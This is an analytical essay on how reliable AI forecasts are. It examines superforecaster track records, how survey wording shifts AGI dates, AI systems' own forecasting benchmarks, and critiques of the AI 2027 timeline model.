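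A short record proves even less if its questions were chosen after the outcomes were known. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. One in twenty such forecasts should come true, so a reader needs to know how the other nineteen turned out, and lists of famous failures leave those out. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think AI forecasting has a special problem. Metaculus raised a similar objection in an earlier dispute over the claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were "near chance". It replied that the claim depended on a small subset of the questions or on a doubtful assumption, and that its pooled forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

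The superforecasters' errors recur in different years, so the case against them is still stronger than any one of these tournaments suggests. They underestimated benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament and AI companies' revenue for 2026. This supports raising their forecasts of near-term capabilities and revenue, but not moving every date earlier, because forecasters started with very different predictions. The AI 2027 group found progress running at about 65% to 75% of the pace it had predicted, so moving its dates earlier would have made its forecasts worse. Dates for effects on jobs or politics also depend on much more than benchmark scores. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* presents its results as a guide to common mistakes and doesn't offer a formula for adjusting long-term forecasts.

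### Comparison with simple rules

On unlikely events, the assumption that nothing will change can outscore a forecaster who knows more, so the failure of individual participants in the 2022 tournament to beat it is less damning than it sounds. Suppose an event has a 2% chance. The assumption amounts to a forecast of 0%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.02. A well-informed forecaster whose estimates are somewhat unsteady might say 15% on this occasion, which has a worse expected score of 0.0365, even though she knows the event is possible.

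Extending the current trend is a harder rule to beat because it captures most of what is predictable about steadily changing quantities and adds no error from a forecaster's own judgment.

Pooling reduces personal error. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations. The reason is easiest to see with a simple average, whose Brier score follows an exact rule:

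score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

If three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, their average forecast is 30%. If the event doesn't happen, their individual Brier scores average 0.137 and the pooled forecast scores 0.09, where lower is better. If it does happen, the scores are 0.537 and 0.49. Pooling lowers the score by 0.047 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts.

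The gain from pooling comes entirely from disagreement among forecasters, so pooling can't remove an error they all share. If everyone in a group forecasts a slowdown, the median forecast will show one too. This may be why the tournament's pooled forecasts showed weak signs of beating "no change" but none of beating the trend.

### Evidence from revisions

Some evidence about calibration is available before any question resolves. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she is sure that next month's news will raise her probability from 30% to 40%, she should say 40% now.

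The rule applies to the average change, so she may still expect to revise in one direction more often than the other. Suppose she has a one-in-four chance of learning something that raises her forecast from 30% to 60%, and otherwise it will fall to 20%. She will revise downwards three times out of four, but the average of her later forecasts is still 30%.

Dates are harder to judge because every month that passes without a milestone being reached moves its expected date later, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. On the log-normal curve that roughly matches Lifland's forecast from April 2025, nine months without the milestone move the median from April 2030 to about October 2030. Small delays like this are normal, and occasional early arrivals balance them. Repeated shifts to earlier dates can't be explained this way, so they are stronger evidence of bias than repeated shifts to later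 ones.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts moved from 2028 to December 2030 in about the same nine months. The passing of time can explain only a small part of that shift, so he must have changed his view of the pace of progress or of how to model it. One large revision is compatible with good calibration, but if he makes several more in the same direction, people who use his forecasts could reasonably start adding a delay of their own.

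The best-documented revision so far comes from LEAP, the monthly expert panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The average of a distribution, like a probability, should already include any change the forecaster expects, so the panel had no reason in 2025 to expect a rise.

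A single rise in the average forecast is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated panel would see one about half the time. Of the 264 panelists, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If each person who moved that far had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen more than one time in five. The panelists had also seen the same nine months of news, so their revisions are closer to one independent observation than to 264. If the institute repeats the question, five consecutive moves of the average in the same direction would be stronger evidence, since a panel equally likely to revise up or down would produce them about 1 time in 16.

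The superforecasters' larger rise may be more informative. They began 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below. If they move towards the experts again, they could have predicted that move, and should have given the experts' view more weight from the start.

### From short horizons to long ones

Many people hope to identify good forecasters on short-term questions and then trust them on long-term ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The 2022 tournament partly tested this hope. Its organizers found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risks, including extinction. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

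This null result also comes from a short record. With 169 participants, chance can move a measured correlation by about 0.08 in either direction. If half of the variation in their short-run scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, which the researchers could easily have missed. They can conclude only that the scores don't yet give a reason to prefer one side's long-run forecasts.

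Direct evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that Muehlhauser looked for a study of many varied forecasts made at least ten years ahead that avoided the usual flaws and found none, partly because old forecasts are often vague and lack probabilities. He also advises against drawing major conclusions from the study he commissioned from Mullins, partly because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen.

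He found two mildly encouraging signs. Accuracy in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* fell less than he had assumed from the common summary that experts decline towards chance at five years. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters picked the likelier side of a question about as well 375 days before it closed as they did at 125 days, although ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at the longer horizon. Superforecasters' accuracy may or may not keep declining this slowly over ten years.

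#### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts with horizons of up to 25 years. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

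The table shows their Brier scores. The "base rate" rule assigned every country the same probability, equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
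| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse at longer horizons partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for any method. Comparing them with the base rate removes most of this effect. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was about a third of the base-rate rule's at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, it was about two-thirds at ten years and nearly nine-tenths at 25, so the experts had lost most of their advantage. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), compared hits with false alarms at every probability threshold and also found the experts ahead at every horizon on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

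Skill can therefore last for decades on some subjects, but the sample is much smaller than it looks. The roughly 2,800 forecasts about nuclear weapons depend on three events, the declarations of India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also acknowledge that the period was calm. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance", whereas AI capabilities have changed much faster than national borders.

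Forecasts of nuclear war show how much a long record can depend on one event. Experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in that first decade, the experts would have scored worse across the ten-year and 25-year questions, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). Likewise, the people who gave the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe will have the best scores every year until one happens.

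### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can easily answer thousands of questions, which largely solves the problem of sample size for short-horizon forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction platforms and from data series such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Comparing the best system, from the company Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The data are also consistent with the superforecasters being slightly more accurate.

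Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it makes some fair objections. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, and its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the resolved questions have the shortest horizons. The latter also reports that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved.

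People and AI systems answer the same questions in a contest on Metaculus, so the comparison doesn't depend on the old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12, which shows that adding many weaker forecasters to a pool can make it worse. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build these systems, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August.

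Simple rules are still hard for AI forecasters to beat. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site had done worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. With 527 forecasters tested at the usual 5% level, up to about 26 would be expected to look better than the price by luck, so Dominus held each to a stricter standard.

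#### Their ranges are too narrow

Yes-or-no questions can't show whether a forecaster's ranges have the right width. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities, such as the year's silver supply shortfall. The outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search a fixed collection of earlier news articles.

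None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. If the questions were independent, chance would move a calibrated model's coverage by only about one percentage point, so this record is long enough to prove overprecision. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. The models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough.

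Asking for a 90% range helped. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt didn't state a confidence level. Newer models from the same company generally did better than older ones, and companies have released stronger models since, so the gap may be smaller now. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add quantile questions to ForecastBench, which would test this on new outcomes.

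#### Measuring how skill decays

AI systems could also help show how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows. Alexander says the main task for research on AI forecasting is to learn how its success declines on less familiar kinds of question. ForecastBench already includes horizons from a week to ten years, but its long-horizon questions will take years to resolve.

Researchers could avoid the wait by training models only on text written before a certain date, such as 2005, and asking them about events 1, 5, 10 and 20 years later. QuantSightBench does this on a scale of months. Doing it over decades would be harder, because there is less old text to train on and any later document included by mistake could reveal the answers. The people writing the questions would also know what had happened, and might choose events that now seem important.

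Another approach is to use simulated worlds. Tetlock and colleagues recommend them because real history happens only once, so nobody can find out whether an event that didn't happen had a 5% chance or a 50% chance. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, to test how well AI systems forecast the effects of a decision. Researchers can replay a game from the same position many times and count how often each outcome follows. The replays could also show how a system's calibration changes between forecasts ten turns ahead and a hundred turns ahead, though its skill might decay at a different rate in the real world.

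## How the wording of a question moves the date

Two people who expect the same future can give dates for general AI that are years or decades apart, because forecasters use names like artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and high-level machine intelligence, and attach different conditions to them. Most of these forecasts have no record that settles whether the event happened, unlike forecasts about replayed Freeciv games, where the program records how each game ended.

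### Five milestones with similar names

The largest published set of dates comes from AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers, asking some about tasks and others about occupations (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked about AGI in spring 2026. Todd's 2025 review of AI timelines gives the date from Metaculus's long-running question about the first general AI system. In November 2026, the news site Digg reported a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for what he calls "minimal AGI".

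| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| LEAP | Most panelists agree that a system on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 (asked in 2026) |
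| Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on set exam and programming benchmarks | 50% by 2031 (as of December 2024) |
| Legg | An AI agent can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Over 50% before 2028 (November 2026) |

Legg's milestone requires only the abilities of a typical person, so it should arrive well before LEAP's, which requires the abilities of a top professional in every office job. Only AI Impacts and Metaculus include physical work. LEAP counts only systems on sale, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers would not qualify.

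These differences explain only some of the spread in dates. The AI Impacts task milestone is harder than LEAP's because it covers physical work, allows no failures, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Its date should therefore be later, but it is three years earlier, even though LEAP asked two and a half years later, after a period of fast progress. The surveys also questioned different people and combined their answers differently. Professional background is not an obvious explanation, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

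### Tasks and occupations

The two AI Impacts questions provide the clearest evidence that wording matters, because the project assigned them to respondents at random. The two groups should have held the same beliefs about AI on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

The two definitions are similar. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when the same is true of every occupation. Under both, respondents should consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

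Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For every occupation, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for tasks. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date. A log-normal curve drawn through the occupations dates gives only about an 18% chance by 2047, against 50% for the supposedly harder tasks milestone.

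The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the survey "full of contradictions" and asks what the gap would mean if respondents believed both dates. Taken literally, the dates imply about seven decades in which machines could do every task better than people but not every job. No individual has to believe this, because each respondent dated only one of the milestones, but the group's two answers are inconsistent with each other.

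Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, and that the question sets differed in more than one word. The occupations group first dated the automation of particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. That may have made them think of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so its date of 2047 leaves out the chance that a war or another disaster stops research. But a disaster would have to be very likely to explain a gap of 69 years.

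The question that produced the later date asked when occupations would be *automatable*, and told respondents to leave adoption aside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes a common mistake when it says that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, which would also push their dates later.

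Most AI researchers probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when a question prompts them. If so, neither 2047 nor 2116 is "what researchers believe", and a summary that gives only one of them hides most of the uncertainty. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to both questions into one curve and showing how widely individual respondents differ. If each group's answers follow a log-normal curve through its 10% and 50% dates, and both groups get equal weight, the combined curve reaches 50% around 2070. This avoids choosing the more convenient number, but 2070 isn't a good answer to either question, because the same curves give the tasks milestone about a 67% chance by then and the occupations milestone about 32%.

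#### Changes from one survey to the next

Wording matters less when the same question is repeated, because any bias it causes is likely to be similar each time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all of the questions from the 2022 survey. Between the two surveys, the tasks date moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, and the occupations date moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. The expected wait fell by just over a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations.

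Researchers gave different dates in answer to the two questions, but both dates moved by a similar amount in a year. That makes the shift more believable than either date, though it could still come partly from a change in who answered, as the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summarizes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The survey's dates are hard to compare with those from other surveys. For example, LEAP's experts were more optimistic about famous open problems in mathematics, but their question also counted AI that only helped people find a solution. This looser condition may explain much of the difference, but we can't tell how much without asking the same group both versions.

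### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Some respondents give the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others give its probability after fixed numbers of years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, so a respondent who gives 40 years for a 50% chance in the first form should give 50% for 40 years in the second.

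In the first survey, in 2016, people asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years, while people asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%. On a log-normal curve with the spread used earlier to approximate Lifland's forecast (σ = 1.25), a 30% chance within 40 years corresponds to a 50% chance within about 77 years. The form of the question can therefore nearly double the median wait, even when the milestone is defined in the same words.

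Asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will. Asking about a list of years suggests that those are the years that matter, and people who are unsure may spread modest probabilities across them. Neither suggestion would affect a respondent with a firm forecast, so the gap between answers to the two questions is a rough measure of how unsettled people's beliefs are.

The survey's published dates combine answers to both forms of the question. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and reads off the year when the average reaches 50%. If more respondents had received the version that asks for probabilities, the 2047 date would probably have been later. LEAP's dates are medians of individual answers, which is another reason not to compare the two sets of dates closely.

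Answers about catastrophe also changed with the wording, though by less. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the survey phrased the question.

### LEAP's date is a conditional one

LEAP first asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they would expect this to happen, assuming that it does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

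The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But it only applies to the 80% of cases in which the event happens this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall one:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

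The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058. A curve that flattens over time would give a date about a year earlier. The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s, about seven years after the headline date of 2050.

The gap between the conditional and overall medians grows quickly as the probability assigned to dates before 2100 falls. With the same conditional dates, a panelist who gave a 60% chance before 2100 would have an overall median in the 2070s, and one who gave 45% would have no median this century. Superforecasters, like the experts, gave 80%, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047. If their ranges were about as wide as the experts', their overall median would be in the mid-2050s.

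This arithmetic is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate lists of answers, and may not come from the same person. Suppose a panel has three members:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2070 | early 2070s |
| Ben | 80% | 2035 | about 2040 |
| Carla | 40% | 2050 | none before 2100 |
| Median of the three | 80% | 2050 | early 2070s |

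Combining the panel's 80% probability with its 2050 date gives a date in the late 2050s, more than a decade earlier than the true median of the panelists' overall forecasts. The error could just as easily make the date too late. To avoid it, the institute would have to calculate each panelist's overall median and then take the median of those.

#### Two definitions in one article

The institute's article on the survey also defines AGI in two ways. The main text uses the conditions in the table of milestones above, while a footnote dates AGI to the first year when an AI product beats the best human results on nearly all non-physical work tasks.

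A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job, but never the best of them, would meet only the main text's standard. One that beat the best humans on 95% of all such tasks but was useless at one occupation would meet only the footnote's. The footnote also sets no limit on cost. The article presents the 2050 median directly after the longer definition and says the forecasts use "this definition", so 2050 is most likely the forecast for the main text's version. Pairing the footnote's definition with that date would describe a forecast that the panel probably never made.

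Both steps also depend on a vote. The 80% is the chance that most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, and they could agree years after a system first meets the conditions, or before any system does. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so the vote may never take place for most of the dates in the forecast.

### The three scenarios for 2030

Another question, in LEAP's first survey in the summer of 2025, had panelists forecast a vote, and the institute at first misreported the result. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

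The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The report published in November 2025 presented the first figure as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

The expected share depends on three things: the chance that progress really is rapid (q), the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it were (a), and the share that would choose it anyway if it weren't (b):

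expected share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Many different beliefs can produce the same answer:

| Chance of rapid progress (q) | Votes for "rapid" if it is (a) | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The answer equals the probability in the middle row because that panelist trusts the panel to be unanimous and right. In general the answer and the probability are not equal, and nobody can recover a panelist's probability from the vote share alone.

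Even the panelist in the middle row might not have answered 23%. She expects either every vote or none to go to "rapid", and none is more likely, so her single best guess is 0%. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is the right answer only because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error, and few survey respondents would work that out. One superforecaster on the panel later wrote that he had read the question as asking for a probability. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% mixes answers to at least two questions in unknown proportions.

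Two readers raised the problem on a discussion forum, and the institute corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario matches best. The researchers defended asking about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas a count of votes can be used to score the forecasters. That is a good reason to include the question, but a survey could also ask panelists for their own probabilities. Comparing the two answers would show how far panelists trust each other's judgement.

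People also disagreed about the scenario descriptions. One of the critics thought that even the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming true by the end of 2030. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought it had already been achieved. Because the question asked only for the best match, a panelist who thinks the slow scenario describes the present and one who thinks it is nearly impossible can both choose "slow" and mean opposite things. The scenarios also combine abilities that arrive at different times. In the slow one, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, a description that was already out of date for mathematics by October 2026.

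### A test for any dated claim

A simple way to check a dated forecast is to ask whether two informed people with the same facts could disagree about whether the event has happened. If they could, the forecast contains uncertainty about what its words mean as well as about the future.

"An 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's published measure" is nearly unambiguous, since people only have to look up a number. The Metaculus question is also fairly clear because it names particular tests, although judges could still argue over a Turing test. Its weakness is that the date may depend on how soon a robot can put together a model car, which is not what most people mean by AGI. Legg's definition is much closer to what they mean, but it is ambiguous, because people can disagree about what a typical person can do and how reliably an AI has to do it. Under the AI Impacts definitions, a single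 task that machines still do badly is enough to show that they can't do "every task", so a sceptic could keep disputing the result for years after most people thought it was settled.

LEAP's vote would produce a definite answer without resolving the experts' disagreement. If 51% of the panel says yes, AGI exists for the purposes of the forecast, even though nearly half of the experts think it doesn't.

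For a claim that fails the test, a forecaster can estimate the size of the problem by imagining one particular future and asking different people when the milestone arrived in it. If one person would say 2028 and another 2034, a forecast of "June 2030" without a definition is too precise, because the wording alone leaves the date uncertain by six years. The forecaster can then choose one reading and write it down, or widen the range to cover both.

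## How much precision timeline models support

A timeline model can turn assumptions about AI progress into a date for a clearly defined milestone. Its output looks far more exact than a survey answer because it gives a probability for every month, but the smooth curve can come from a handful of guesses.

Timeline models usually use Monte Carlo simulation. The builder writes equations for progress from today's AI to the milestone and gives each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. A computer picks one value at random from each range, calculates when the milestone arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. If the milestone arrives by 2030 in 4,000 of 10,000 runs, the model's probability of arrival by 2030 is 40%.

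Suppose a milestone requires AI's time horizon to double ten times, and each doubling takes 4.5 months. Every run of a timeline model with these fixed inputs gives 45 months. If the modeler instead draws the doubling time from a log-normal distribution with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, 80% of runs give between 25 and 90 months. Making the number of doublings uncertain too, with an 80% range of 7 to 14, widens the result only to between 23 and 97 months, because most of the uncertainty comes from the doubling time.

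None of these versions allows for a bend in the trend or for a milestone that requires more than a longer time horizon, and running the simulation more times wouldn't add either possibility.

### The April 2025 model

The AI 2027 forecasters built two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one started from METR's estimate that the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and extended the trend to the level the forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put that level at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland at ten years. The first doubling took 4.5 months in the median case.

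The shape of the trend mattered most. In about 45% of the runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then a geometric series, T0 + 0.9T0 + 0.81T0 and so on, and solving it for the time horizon gives:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H0 is the time horizon at the start, T0 is the length of the first doubling, here 4.5 months, and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, here 0.1. The doubling times never add up to more than T0/α, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Counting from April 2025, that is January 2029, and the formula has no meaning after that date.

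The table gives the waiting time before adding the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which the model included in every run. A month of work is 167 hours.

| Time horizon needed | Doublings of constant length | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's, but the accelerating curve reaches it less than eight months later. Two forecasters who disagree widely about what a superhuman coder needs can therefore publish similar dates, which a reader could mistake for agreement about the evidence.

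### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long examination of the model and its code. One of the main findings was that the time to reach an infinite horizon, T0/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon, H0. In the model, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would still reach an infinite horizon after 45 months. It would meet Jurkovic's requirement after about 44.6 months on the accelerating curve, compared with 17 years if the doublings were of constant length.

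The original simulation also used fixed values for H0 and α. METR's own graph shows wide error bars on H0, and α has a large effect on the date. The table shows how many months pass before the curve becomes infinite, for doubling times at the bottom, middle and top of the model's 80% range.

| First doubling | α = 0.08 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 31 | 25 | 17 |
| 4.5 months | 56 | 45 | 30 |
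| 9 months | 113 | 90 | 60 |

The original simulation could produce only the results in the middle column. The forecasters had no measurement of α and could have chosen either of the other values. They later used 0.08, and a graph on the AI 2027 website used 0.15.

titotal also criticized that graph. It showed a single curve rising steeply through METR's data, and members of the team later plotted new AI models on it to show that progress matched their forecast. But the simulation had not produced the curve. Lifland explained that he had drawn it with a 15% reduction per doubling, to show roughly the path in the scenario. The graph also left out the two earliest models in METR's data and gave the newest one a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Comparing new results with the graph therefore did not test the simulation's forecast.

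The presentation of the second, more complicated model also differed from its calculation. In the write-up, a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for when AI would reach the benchmark's ceiling. The code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, with ranges of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The forecasters said they had adjusted the fitted dates for other factors, which is reasonable, but a reader could easily have taken the adjusted dates for the output of a measured trend.

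titotal's most general argument concerns the data. METR had published time horizons for only 11 models, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the accelerating formula above and the other sped up more gently. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave a few months. With other choices about which data to trust, titotal drew six curves whose dates for superhuman coding ran from within a year to never. When curves that fit the past equally well disagree this much about the future, the data haven't chosen between them, so the forecaster's judgement has to.

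### The forecasters' reply

The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. In December 2025, they answered the critique at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. With Lifland's inputs, fixing the errors and making some improvements moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

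One bug accounts for nine months of that shift. In the model, AI already made research 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to use the geometric mean of the added speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87 and gives a multiplier of 1.87. The simulation's ranges did not account for the chance of such a mistake, but Lifland had moved his personal forecast later, to 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes.

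The forecasters reply that nobody should change H0, the starting horizon, alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter time horizon must also have a much longer doubling time. By this logic, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection that the model ignores where AI is today, but it makes the forecast depend even more on T0 and α, which the 11 data points constrain poorly.

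They also defend the accelerating curve. Because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and growth must at some point be faster than exponential to get there. They add that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between them. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland guessed that it becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months. When he compared the formula with his intuitions, he found it too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he found no better function that was equally simple.

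The most important disagreement is about whether anyone should rely on such a model. titotal accepts toy models as exercises but objects to people basing life decisions on them, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answer that everyone acts on some view of the future. A student who enrols in law school because AI forecasts seem too speculative is in effect assuming that AI won't disrupt the profession soon. They compare their work to war games about Taiwan, which armies run without expecting a war to follow the script, and conclude that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone.

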